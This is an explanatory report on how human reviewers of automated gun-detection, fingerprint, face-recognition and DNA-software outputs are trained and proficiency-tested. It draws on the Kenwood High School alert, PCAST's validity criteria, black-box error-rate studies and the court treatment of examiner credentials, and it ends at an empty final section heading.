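# Proficiency Testing and Training Standards for Human Reviewers of Automated Forensic and Sensor Alerts

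## What a human reviewer of an automated alert does

Police forces, crime laboratories and schools use automated systems to detect gunshots, spot weapons on camera and search fingerprint and face databases. A person usually reviews a system's output before anyone acts on it. An alert is an output that requires this human decision, and a reviewer is the person who confirms or overrides it. The reviewer's decision can lead to arrests and prosecutions, so it matters how well reviewers do the task and how their performance is measured. Forensic laboratories use training standards and proficiency tests (repeated tests on items with known answers) for their own staff. But many reviewers of alerts are school security staff, police officers or employees of the company that sells the system, and the requirements for demonstrating their competence are much less settled.

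### One alert, from camera to police officer

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, software connected to the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, issued an alert for a possible gun. The software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches camera images for objects that resemble firearms. It had flagged Taki Allen, a student who had been eating Doritos outside the school with friends after football practice.

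Alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who pass them to school security (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). In this case, a company spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the monitoring staff saw "what appeared to be a firearm". Two school safety officials and a police department liaison then reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the district's rules, a cancelled alert leads to no further action.

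The school's principal, however, had received the same alert by text. The Banner reported that an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education found the principal had opened the video, paused it to enlarge the image and missed the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Four teenagers allege in a November 2026 lawsuit that officers drew guns on them, ordered them to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them.

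Two groups of reviewers looked at the same alert and reached opposite conclusions. The company's staff made a false confirmation, which means they accepted an alert that was wrong. The district's staff correctly made an override, a decision against the algorithm's output, but their decision did not reach the person who called the police. A test of how well reviewers tell guns from crisp packets might have exposed the company's error, but it would not have detected the failure to pass on the district's decision.

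The inspector general concentrated on the second. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the recommendations include a review of how many people receive alerts (fifteen received this one, ten of them in the police department) and twice-yearly training on who notifies whom. The press accounts mention no recommendation to test reviewers' accuracy.

### Three kinds of review

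The Kenwood reviewers were judging a detection. In this task, a reviewer looks at an image or listens to a recording and decides whether it contains what the sensor reported, such as a gun or a gunshot. The answer is yes or no, and police may already be waiting for it. The reviewer has no second image to compare with the first and relies only on a general idea of what guns look like.

Comparing a trace with a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches from a database, is slower and more specialised. *Forensic Technology* (2021), an assessment of fingerprint, face and DNA software by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, gives the fullest official account of this work. For a latent print, which is a finger or palm mark from a crime scene, an examiner first decides whether the print is good enough to search. The examiner or the software then marks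 the minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. The software scores the marked print against the prints in a database and returns the candidate list. Finally, the examiner compares the candidates' prints with the latent print and decides whether the same finger or palm left both.

A fingerprint system's ranking is a weak guide to whether a candidate matches. When the FBI tested its own system in 2018, the right print came first in 63.3% to 69.6% of searches, so an examiner who always accepted the top candidate would have been wrong about a third of the time. Results depended heavily on the quality of the mark. The right print appeared in the top twenty for 94.4% of marks that examiners rated "good" and 32.8% of those they rated "ugly". If the person who left the mark is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. The similarity score determines the order of the list, but it does not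 measure the strength of the evidence that two prints match.

Face searches follow the same pattern. The software turns a photograph into a mathematical template and returns the most similar faces on file, typically 20 to 100 of them, although one state laboratory told GAO that it may get five. The software can return a list no matter how poor the photograph is. The reviewer influences the search beforehand by choosing the photograph and sometimes editing it. A legal expert told GAO that some analysts add open eyes over closed ones to improve their chances of a result.

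Human reviewers can also improve accuracy. GAO cites a study in which the best face recognition algorithm was more accurate than 73% of trained analysts, but pairing that algorithm with a trained analyst gave the best results. The large public evaluations, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), test only the software, although NIST acknowledges that the analyst's decision from the candidate list is what matters in an investigation.

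Interpreting a computed number is a different sort of job again. When a DNA sample contains material from several people, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping, software that models many possible combinations of contributors. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA evidence if the person of interest contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead

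A ratio above 1 supports the view that the person contributed DNA, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The values run from close to zero to more than two quintillion. The reviewer has no single match to accept or reject. The reviewer's mistakes tend to occur before the calculation, when an analyst removes artefacts (peaks in the data that come from the laboratory process and not from anyone's DNA) and may set the number of contributors, or after it, when someone has to explain what the ratio means.

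That second step is easy to get wrong, because a likelihood ratio is not the probability that the person's DNA is in the sample. If a suspect was one of a million equally plausible people before the DNA result, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 moves the odds from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, so the suspect is still very probably not the source. Ratios that high are rare for people whose DNA is not in the sample. In a study with data from 31 laboratories, the FBI found 20 ratios above 10,000 among 28.25 million tests of people known not to have contributed.

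GAO heard that some investigators read the likelihood ratio as the chance that the suspect is guilty. GAO's own Senate testimony, *Forensic Technology* (Howard, 2024), made a similar mistake by describing the ratio as a measure of how probable it is that the sample contains the person's DNA, a reading that GAO's 2021 assessment had warned against. Laboratories also differ over what to report. Some treat any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, a practice that the scientific working group on DNA methods advises against and that the Department of Justice does not allow its analysts to follow.

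### How many confirmed alerts are real

In the first two kinds of review, where the answer is yes or no, a reviewer can confirm a wrong alert (a false confirmation) or dismiss a correct one (a false dismissal). Sensitivity is the share of correct alerts that the reviewer confirms, and specificity is the share of wrong alerts that the reviewer dismisses.

The officer who receives a confirmed alert needs to know the predictive value, which is the share of confirmed alerts that are real. It depends on both the reviewer and the base rate, the share of incoming alerts that are real.

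predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When most alerts are wrong, nearly all the gain in predictive value, the share of confirmed alerts that are real, comes from rejecting wrong ones. If 1,000 alerts come in and 60 are real, a reviewer who confirms 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the wrong ones sends the police 57 real alerts and 47 wrong ones, for a predictive value of 55%. Cutting false confirmations to 1% would let through only about nine wrong alerts and raise the predictive value to about 86%. Confirming all 60 real alerts, with false confirmations still at 5%, would raise it only to 56%.

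An estimate of 60 real alerts in 1,000 may be too high. The inspector general found that Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts to Baltimore County staff since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That percentage only roughly indicates how many alerts involved real guns, because it partly reflects what reviewers decided. The table repeats the calculation with 10 real alerts in 1,000, keeping sensitivity at 95%.

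| Real alerts per 1,000 | Wrong alerts that the reviewer confirms | Real alerts passed on | Wrong alerts passed on | Predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% | 57 | 47 | 55% |
| 60 | 1% | 57 | 9.4 | 86% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |

At the lower base rate, a reviewer would have to confirm no more than about one in 600 wrong alerts to get back to 86%. So no single error rate is good enough everywhere, and a reviewer who is adequate with one sensor could be close to useless with another.

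Longer candidate lists give a reviewer more chances to accept a wrong face. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, every face on a list of 50 is wrong. A reviewer with a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each face, independently of the others, has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one. The real risk per face is probably higher than for a random pair of strangers, because the software selects the faces most similar to the one in the photograph.

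False dismissals are harder to detect. In the first example, the reviewer dismisses 896 alerts, three of them real. Where a dismissal ends the matter, as it does in Baltimore County, the agency learns of those three only if a later event reveals them. An agency can check its confirmed alerts and count how many were wrong, but it can't calculate its reviewers' sensitivity from ordinary records. It needs items with known answers to do that.

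### Training, tests and certificates

A test, unlike a course, checks a reviewer's answers against known correct ones. A training record shows, at most, that a person received instruction. Baltimore County could not show even that. Investigators were told that administrators had received in-person Omnilert training before the system went live, but the investigators got no attendance logs to confirm it and found that nobody had received individual training.

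A competency test comes at the end of training, before a person does live work. Passing it shows that the person could do the task on that day, with those items. A proficiency test retests working examiners and can reveal declining skill, bad habits, or faults in a laboratory's equipment or procedures. How well a pass predicts casework performance depends on whether the items are as hard as casework and whether examiners know they are being tested. In 2020, 87% of publicly funded US crime laboratories used competency tests and 98% took part in proficiency testing, according to federal survey figures in *Forensic Science Environmental Scan 2023*, a NIST review of the field (Swofford, 2024). Only 11% ran blind tests, which look like ordinary work to the examiner.

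Certification is an independent body's recognition that a person has the knowledge and skills for a profession. It does not give an error rate, and in a 2019 survey some forensic practitioners who opposed making it compulsory doubted that it showed competence at all. Accreditation applies to organisations, and about 90% of publicly funded laboratories had it in 2020. The accrediting body examines a laboratory's management, technical methods and quality of work, but does not establish that a particular examiner gets the right answer or that the method works. Swofford points out that the two international standards behind most accreditation contain no discipline-specific rules for examining, interpreting or reporting forensic evidence. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose 2016 report set scientific criteria for forensic methods, held that accreditation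 cannot replace empirical evidence of validity.

These percentages describe traditional crime laboratories, where forensic quality control is strongest. In 2009, 83% of publicly funded laboratories had accreditation, compared with 15% in a survey of members of the International Association for Identification, a professional body whose members tend to work outside traditional crime laboratories. School safety offices and vendors' monitoring rooms are even less like those laboratories.

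GAO found that certification for latent print examiners is optional, and that the proficiency tests most laboratories require give little feedback on harder cases. Stakeholders told GAO in 2021 that reviewers of candidate face recognition matches had no standardised training or certification, although professional groups were working on both. The assessment did not cover gunshot or weapon detectors.

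In response, GAO presented more training and common standards as two options for policymakers. Training could cover cognitive bias, the limits of each system and which images or prints are too poor to search, while standards could make practice more consistent between agencies. GAO cautioned that small agencies may lack the money and staff to develop courses, that a new standard can take from 18 months to a decade, and that it is unclear which of the several groups already producing training should set the requirements. It stressed that these were options, not recommendations, and did not assess how effective they might be.

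## PCAST's two tests of validity and what they ask of an examiner

Training and common standards, the two options GAO put to policymakers, are worth having only if they make reviewers more accurate, and that has to be measured. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) makes the fullest argument for measuring it. PCAST was a council of scientists and engineers who advised the White House. In 2015, after a highly critical 2009 review by the National Research Council, President Obama asked PCAST what else scientists could do to make forensic evidence valid. The council limited its answer to feature-comparison methods, in which an examiner decides whether a trace from a crime scene and a sample from a known source have the same origin. Examples include comparisons of fingerprints, DNA, bullet marks and shoeprints.

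### The black box in the examiner's head

PCAST called a method objective if its instructions are exact enough for a machine, or a person using almost no judgement, to carry out. DNA analysis of a sample from one person comes close to this, and scientists can check it one step at a time. A subjective method leaves important steps to the examiner's judgement. In fingerprint work, the examiner picks the features to compare and decides how much agreement is enough. Examiners differ on whether to look for a fixed number of shared features, such as eight or twelve, and on whether a single unexplained difference rules out a match or can be discounted if there are enough similarities.

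Because nobody can inspect an examiner's judgement directly, PCAST treated it as a "black box" and held that scientists could assess it only by its results. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners reached their decisions.

Decades of experience don't show that a fingerprint examiner is accurate, because examiners rarely learn who really left a print. PCAST accepted that experience is enough for some other experts, such as a surgeon who judges whether a colleague acted properly in the operating theatre. But a fingerprint examiner can work through thousands of cases without finding out which decisions were wrong, much as alert reviewers seldom learn which real alerts they dismissed. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the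 FBI had made 11 million identifications over 11 years and knew of one mistake. The witness assumed that every mistake had come to light. The FBI's own experiments later pointed to a rate of about one in several hundred.

PCAST considered training an even weaker foundation than experience, since completing a course shows neither that the method works nor that the person can use it. It also found the written criteria of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners circular. The association lets an examiner declare a common origin when two marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as the point at which the examiner considers a different origin a "practical impossibility". When PCAST raised the problem, the FBI Laboratory responded by defining practical impossibility in terms of sufficient agreement.

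### Foundational validity, validity as applied and Rule 702

A method can work in general and still go wrong in the hands of a particular examiner, so PCAST set a separate test for each. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that researchers have measured and that suit the intended use. The council defined the three terms as follows:

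- Repeatable: with known probability, an examiner gets the same result when analysing samples from the same sources.
- Reproducible: with known probability, different examiners get the same result when analysing the same samples.
- Accurate: with known probabilities, an examiner gets the right result both for samples from the same source and for samples from different sources.

PCAST's two tests require performance to be measured and good enough for the job, but not perfect. An examiner who makes the same mistake every time gives repeatable but inaccurate results.

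PCAST also set conditions for the studies that produce these numbers. The studies need enough examiners, and their samples must be like those in real cases. The examiners and the people they deal with must not know the answers. The researchers should fix the design in advance, have no stake in the outcome, and share their data. Separate groups should also reach similar results.

Validity as applied means that an examiner has reliably used a valid method in practice. PCAST matched its two tests to the wording of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts. In 2016, the rule allowed a qualified expert to testify if the testimony would help the judge or jury, rested on sufficient facts or data and was the product of "reliable principles and methods", and if the expert had "reliably applied" those methods to the facts of the case. PCAST intended foundational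 validity as the scientific counterpart of the clause on principles and methods, and validity as applied as the counterpart of the clause on their application. It left the courts to decide admissibility. Over half the states had similar rules at the time, and the others used versions of an older test based on whether a technique is generally accepted in its field.

For any feature-comparison method, validity as applied requires tests that measure how often the examiner reaches the correct answer. The examiner must also open the procedures, results and laboratory notes to review, and must not claim more than the studies support. PCAST spelled this out for fingerprints. From a scientific standpoint, the expert:

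1. has taken proficiency tests that cover the full range of prints in casework, and reports the results;
2. discloses whether he or she recorded the features of the crime-scene print in writing before comparing it with the known print;
3. provides a written analysis that explains the selection and comparison of features;
4. discloses whether he or she knew any other facts of the case that might influence the conclusion;
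5. verifies that the print is similar in quality to those in the foundational studies.

The item on other facts requires only disclosure, so an examiner who knew that the suspect had confessed could satisfy it by saying so. PCAST wanted laboratories to keep such facts from examiners, and courts to look at what a laboratory had done about bias, but it did not require the individual examiner to be unaware of the facts.

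PCAST wanted every laboratory to require examiners to record the features they mark on a crime-scene print before comparing it with another print. This record lets someone else see whether the examiner changed those features later. FBI scientists had found that in more than 90% of identification decisions, examiners changed the features they had marked after seeing an apparently matching print. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield of Portland, Oregon, and reinterpreted five of the original seven points to fit Mayfield's finger.

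### Error rates in the fingerprint studies

In 2016 PCAST found only two properly designed black-box studies of fingerprint comparison. The larger, which FBI scientists and collaborators published in 2011, used 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same source and 224 from different sources. To make the different-source pairs realistic, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for known prints that closely resembled the crime-scene ones. Each of 169 examiners judged 100 pairs. They made six false identifications (false confirmations, in the terms used for alerts) in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of different-source prints, a rate of 0.17%, or 1 in 604. They correctly matched 92.5% of the same-source pairs.

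When calculating error rates, the council counted only conclusive decisions because prosecutors rarely use inconclusive ones against a defendant. In its extreme example, examiners return 990 inconclusive answers, ten false identifications and no correct answers. An error rate of 1% across all 1,000 answers would be technically right, but every match the examiners declared was wrong.

PCAST also thought that juries should hear the upper 95% confidence bound, which is roughly the highest true error rate that the results can reasonably support. For *n* independent tests without a mistake, the bound is the rate *p* that solves:

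(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a reviewer makes no mistakes in 100 tests, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.0%. With only ten tests the bound is 26%, so a reviewer with a perfect score could still be wrong about one time in four. For the FBI study, the bound is 0.33%, or 1 in 306.

The other study, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), came from the Miami-Dade Police Department and tested the standard sequence of analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. By PCAST's calculation, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons. That rate was about 25 times the rate in the FBI study, even though the task should have been easier because the researchers had not searched a large database for lookalikes.

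| Study | False identifications | Estimated rate | Upper 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The Miami-Dade researchers believed that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors but could not be certain. PCAST kept them in its main figure because it held that researchers should not discard errors after seeing the results. That seems right for measuring how often the whole process names the wrong person. For training, the distinction matters a great deal, because an examiner who misreads ridges needs different help from one who ticks the wrong box.

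The FBI team also measured repeatability. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 of the examiners judge 25 pairs each a second time after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. Examiners who had made four of the false identifications saw those pairs again, and none repeated the error.

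On this evidence, PCAST found fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, but with a false positive rate that was "substantial" and probably higher than jurors expected. Mock jurors in one experiment estimated the rate at 1 in 5.5 million. PCAST added that the rate might be higher in casework than in the studies, because the examiners in the studies knew they were being tested.

Few other methods did as well, though DNA analysis of simple samples passed. Firearms analysis fell short because it had only one suitable study, and the council found no adequate studies to support bitemark analysis or the matching of a shoeprint to a particular shoe. It accepted some of the software that interprets DNA mixtures, but only for mixtures with three contributors in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

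### Prints that come from a database search

In a later experiment, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 practising examiners and collected 14,224 responses. This experiment is closer to alert review because its known prints came from searches of the FBI's current fingerprint system. That system is bigger than the one behind the 2011 study and better at finding similar prints from the wrong person, which gave reason to fear more false identifications. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that each examiner received 20 same-source and 80 different-source pairs, without knowing the proportion, and could not skip any or change their order.

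| Response | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The 0.2% is a share of all responses to different-source pairs. Counting only conclusive responses, as PCAST did, raises it to about 0.3%, still far below the Miami-Dade figure. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased false identifications. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the average risk is too high for nearly everyone else in the study and far too low for that participant.

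Even a rate this low matters when true matches are rare. Suppose examiners work through 50 lists of 20 candidate prints, and each list contains the right print once. They would compare 1,000 pairs, of which 50 are true matches. At the study's rates, they would make about 31 correct identifications and two wrong ones. If only ten of the 1,000 pairs were true matches, they would make about six correct identifications and still two wrong ones.

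Examiners missed true matches much more often than they reported false ones. They wrongly excluded 4.2% of the same-source pairs and gave no conclusion on another third. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a similar pattern in a study of palm prints by 226 examiners, with a false identification rate of 0.7% and a false exclusion rate of 9.5%. A second examiner is also less likely to catch a missed match than a false identification. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, no two examiners made the same false identification, but other examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions. Many laboratories have a second examiner check only the identifications.

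The experiment differs from casework in a few ways. Examiners judged one pair at a time instead of a ranked list, they knew they were in a study, and all 150 crime-scene-style prints came from only 23 people. It also tested trained fingerprint examiners, so its low error rate is not evidence of how accurate a security guard or patrol officer would be.

### Objections from prosecutors and laboratories

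The Justice Department announced that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents prosecutors, wrote to President Obama of its "substantial concern" about the report's logic. The Justice Department lists a statement by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors among the outside criticisms of the report's analysis and accuracy. The Department's own rebuttal is the most detailed and cites court rulings up to November 2020.

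Part of the dispute is over whether feature comparison is metrology, the science of measurement, as PCAST had classed it. The Department of Justice answered that examiners look at patterns and report their conclusions in words, whereas the international vocabulary PCAST cited reserves "measurement" for properties with a magnitude. The Department has a good case on the definition, but the definition matters little because researchers can count how often an "identification" is wrong, whatever they call the procedure.

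The Department says that the label has no bearing on admissibility. It relies on *Kumho Tire* (1999), in which the Supreme Court said that an inquiry into reliability may focus on an expert's personal knowledge or experience. A court can therefore accept experience as a legal basis for testimony without knowing how often the witness is wrong.

The Department of Justice also rejected the requirement that a study meet all of the council's conditions. It agreed that none of them was controversial on its own, but pointed out that US drug and device regulators treat their guidance on study design as non-binding, and that the international laboratory standard lets each laboratory decide how to validate its methods. It preferred the approach of a 2017 review in which the American Association for the Advancement of Science weighed all the fingerprint research together, because imperfect studies can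 support one another.

PCAST was more flexible in practice than its critics acknowledged. It counted the FBI study as properly designed, while noting that the study lacked the independent third parties that PCAST's own conditions required. This lends some support to the FBI's (2016) complaint that PCAST had applied its criteria inconsistently.

The most serious disagreement is over whether an error rate from a study applies to anyone outside it. The Department of Justice argued that it does not. Rates depend on the difficulty of the samples and the skill of the participants, and the studies leave out the second examiner who would check an identification in a real laboratory. Errors also cluster. In the 2011 FBI study, five of the 169 examiners made all six. This is a good reason not to tell a jury that a particular witness is wrong once in 604 cases, and an equally good reason to test the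 witness, as the council's second test of validity requires.

The FBI also objected to PCAST's claim that proficiency testing is the only way to establish validity as applied. It quoted the National Research Council's 2009 recommendation of blind tests "not as a way to determine error rates" but as a more precise test of a worker's accuracy. The quotation supports PCAST more than the FBI, because the council drew the same distinction as PCAST, that black-box studies measure the method and proficiency tests measure the person.

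How much a second examiner helps is still uncertain. The Department of Justice wrote that second examiners in the Miami-Dade study had detected all the false identifications, but its footnote shows that they returned answers on only 15 of the 42 false identifications. None of those 15 answers repeated the error, but by the formula above a second examiner could still miss up to 18% of false identifications. The Department had also suggested to PCAST that two examiners' error rates could be multiplied. The council disagreed because a difficult print may mislead both examiners.

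### PCAST's reply and the problem with Rule 702

PCAST (2017) answered its critics in an addendum after receiving responses from 26 parties and considering more than 400 papers they had cited. The FBI had said the original report left out many published studies that seemed to meet the council's criteria. When the council asked for those studies, the Justice Department replied in late December 2016 that it had none to add.

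The council still held that subjective methods must be tested to establish their validity. Many respondents believed that such a method could be valid without testing, but according to PCAST none of them named another way to establish it. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often act on experience before firm evidence exists. The council replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule requires them to use "reliable principles and methods". The developer of one DNA program argued that testing was unnecessary because the program's mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. The council rejected this argument because, even if the mathematics was sound, the program's assumptions about DNA profiles could be wrong.

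The fingerprint specialists feared that black-box studies would take money from work on objective methods. PCAST conceded that fingerprint research should now favour objective methods, because the subjective method had already passed. A field without evidence from black-box studies could either run them or stop offering subjective testimony and develop an objective method instead.

The council said that firearms analysis lacked foundational validity, which it said corresponds to a requirement of Rule 702, yet it also said that courts were free to admit firearms evidence. In *PCAST on "Foundational Validity," Evidentiary Reliability, and the Admissibility of "Firearms Analysis"* (2016), David Kaye, who writes on forensic science and the law, identified three ways to reconcile these statements. A state court might not be bound by that part of the rule, a court might reject the council's equation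 of its scientific standard with the legal one, or a court might read the firearms studies differently. Kaye also objected that the council used "validity" and "reliability" differently from their established meanings in statistics, where reliability usually means consistency alone.

This criticism does not weaken the case for measuring accuracy, but it means that judges may still admit evidence that fails PCAST's test and are not bound to admit evidence that passes.

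### Live alerts and reviewers outside laboratories

PCAST was concerned with testimony at trial. It stated that it had not addressed the use of forensic methods in criminal investigations, and in its 2016 report it accepted that investigators may use more exploratory methods. Much alert review happens at that earlier stage. The students at Kenwood High School allege that police handcuffed and searched them over an alert that no judge had occasion to examine.

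Reviewing face recognition matches fits PCAST's definition of feature comparison, since the reviewer compares an image from an investigation with one of a known person. PCAST did not evaluate the practice, but it said that others could apply its approach to any feature-comparison method. Reviewing gunshot and weapon alerts doesn't fit the definition, because there is no known sample to compare them with.

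The five requirements for fingerprint experts also depend on a laboratory setting, with case notes, regular testing and time to write an analysis. Someone in a monitoring room has to decide at once whether an object is a gun, but can still take a test with known answers. PCAST's example of a blind test comes from airport security, where the Transportation Security Administration sends weapons and explosives through checkpoints in luggage to see how often screeners detect them.

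## Proficiency tests and what a pass shows

Collaborative Testing Services, an American company, first offered its fingerprint comparison proficiency test for examiners in 1983 and now runs it twice a year, according to the *CTS Forensics Program* entry in EPTIS, an online directory of proficiency tests.

### Buying and taking a test

Ron Smith & Associates releases its *Latent Print Comparison Proficiency Test* each spring and autumn. The test costs $325 to $375. The company assembles latent prints and prints from known people, then has its own staff and outsiders try the test before release to set the expected answers. A test administrator at the laboratory assigns the test to an examiner through a website. The images arrive on paper, on disc or as a download.

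For the autumn 2026 round, the company planned to release the test on 10 August and accept answers until 6 November. Examiners would have up to 88 days, whereas the district staff who cancelled the Kenwood High School alert took two minutes. Before submitting answers, examiners fill in a short survey about their credentials, their experience and their agency's procedures. The company then publishes the expected answers, sends participants a report showing how theirs compare, and later issues a summary of everyone's results.

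Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that laboratories ask analysts to treat the test like a routine case. Most of the researchers worked at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory independent of the police. Houston scores the answer that the first examiner and the checking examiner agree on, so a pass there is a joint result and may be weak evidence of either examiner's own ability.

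A test provider may leave others to decide who has failed. Forensic Testing Services (2024), which sells a gunshot residue test among others, sets the right answer using what it knows about the source of the material, laboratory analysis before release, and the consensus of participants' answers. Consensus is the weakest of these, because most participants can be wrong together. The company highlights in yellow any answer that looks inconsistent with the right one, but the laboratory and its accrediting body judge whether that answer counts as a failure and whether to respond with retraining, a review of past cases or nothing.

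The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 applies to organisations that run proficiency tests, and a second, ISO/IEC 17025, applies to testing laboratories. ANAB, an American accrediting body, has accredited Collaborative Testing Services under ISO/IEC 17043 and the Houston laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. Accredited laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, but neither standard sets a maximum error rate for an individual examiner.

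It is unclear whether the tests assess individuals or laboratories. Ron Smith & Associates advertises its product as a test of individuals' competency. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article about the Houston laboratory, describes declared tests as a minimal check on the laboratory as a whole. It adds that the commercial maker does not claim the results are suitable for estimating error rates.

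### What a perfect score proves

Rearranged, PCAST's formula for the upper 95% confidence bound after *n* independent items without a mistake is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Items answered without a mistake | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

An examiner who gets one item in 10 wrong has a 28% chance of a perfect score on 12 items, and one who gets one in 20 wrong has a 54% chance. An examiner who took a 12-item test twice a year would need more than 12 years to answer 299 items, and by then the early results would be weak evidence of current skill.

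A pass shows less about false identifications, because only some items give the examiner a chance to make one. If three of the 12 prints come from people whose known prints are not in the packet, the first row of the table applies. Black-box studies have the same limit when used to assess individuals. In the study that To and Cuellar describe, an examiner who made no false identifications on the 80 different-source pairs would still have an upper bound of 3.7% on their false identification rate.

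Alert reviewers may need to meet a much stricter standard. In the earlier example, where ten of every 1,000 alerts were real, the reviewer had to confirm no more than about one wrong alert in 600. To demonstrate that accuracy without a single mistake, the reviewer would have to dismiss about 1,800 wrong alerts. A test that long would be impractical in fingerprint work, where one comparison can take hours. A camera reviewer spending ten seconds per image would need five hours, which an employer could spread over several weeks.

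Pooling the scores of many reviewers gives a tighter bound much sooner, but only on their average.

### Easy items and best behaviour

The president of Collaborative Testing Services once said of the market for its proficiency tests, "Easy tests are favored by the community." Garrett and Mitchell (2018) quote the remark in *The Proficiency of Experts* and point out that an expert who works mainly for the courts has little to gain from voluntary testing and much to lose. The laboratory chooses and pays for the test, and a defence lawyer may later use a poor result against its staff, a possibility that Ron Smith & Associates mentions on its sales page.

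Even so, Garrett and Mitchell found "surprisingly high" rates of false identification in fingerprint proficiency tests from 1995 to 2016. Those rates don't directly measure errors in casework. Ron Smith & Associates complains, with some justification, that published results have usually come without information about who took the test, which is why it added the survey. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a high error rate came from a group of experienced examiners or one that included many trainees.

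Laboratories may also give declared tests special treatment. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* describes a study in which the US Centers for Disease Control compared clinical laboratories' results on declared and blind tests. For the blind tests, the researchers sent in samples with false paperwork without telling anyone. Most of the laboratories had perfect scores on the declared tests but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. Laboratories had given declared samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

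The article attributes the gap to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being watched. But sending a test sample to another laboratory seems more deliberate than that. The study concerned medical testing, so the gap may be a different size for fingerprints or camera alerts, but a forensic laboratory has much the same reasons to put its best people on a declared test.

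### Credentials in court

Courts could demand better evidence than this, but they usually ask for less. Rule 702 lets a witness qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". According to Garrett and Mitchell, judges tend to accept a description of the witness's training and experience and move quickly to the method. They often deny the other side's requests for the witness's test results.

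Garrett and Mitchell argue that judges use credentials as a proxy for proficiency, and that the proxy is poor. Social scientists who study expertise consider an expert to be someone who performs a task better than other people can, and the way to find out is to test them. The law already requires court interpreters to pass language examinations and clinical laboratories to take part in regular proficiency testing with public results. But a fingerprint examiner can testify that a defendant left a print without showing any particular success rate at matching prints.

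Garrett and Mitchell argue that judges should consider proficiency test results, where they exist, when deciding whether a witness qualifies as an expert. Judges should require such results from "black-box" experts such as fingerprint examiners, and should let jurors hear the results for any expert who testifies. Garrett and Mitchell believe that anyone whose opinions could be proved wrong can take a test of this kind.

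A pass on an easy, declared test could become just one more credential. Garrett and Mitchell recognise that existing tests are often neither challenging nor realistic, so their proposal depends on better tests.

Jurors are unlikely to make up for the missing information. In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, Koehler (2018) presented three false statements about forensic science to 322 Americans eligible for jury service. One was that tests in recent decades provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that US courts have admitted. More than four in five believed each statement, and 64% believed all three. If a court doesn't tell jurors about error rates, many will probably assume that somebody has measured them and found them tiny.

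Koehler agrees with PCAST that a claim of accuracy needs empirical tests. Koehler also argues that judges should look to the wider scientific community when they assess the data, because the examiners who testify have a stake in the result. The only suitable study of firearms comparison that PCAST found in 2016 estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. Koehler doubted that any court had told jurors about these figures.

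The president of the National District Attorneys Association countered this argument by saying that feature comparison is partly "technical" or "specialized" knowledge and so need not meet a scientific standard of validity. That may be a reasonable reading of Rule 702, but technicians can make false identifications just as scientists can.

### Disguised cases in Houston

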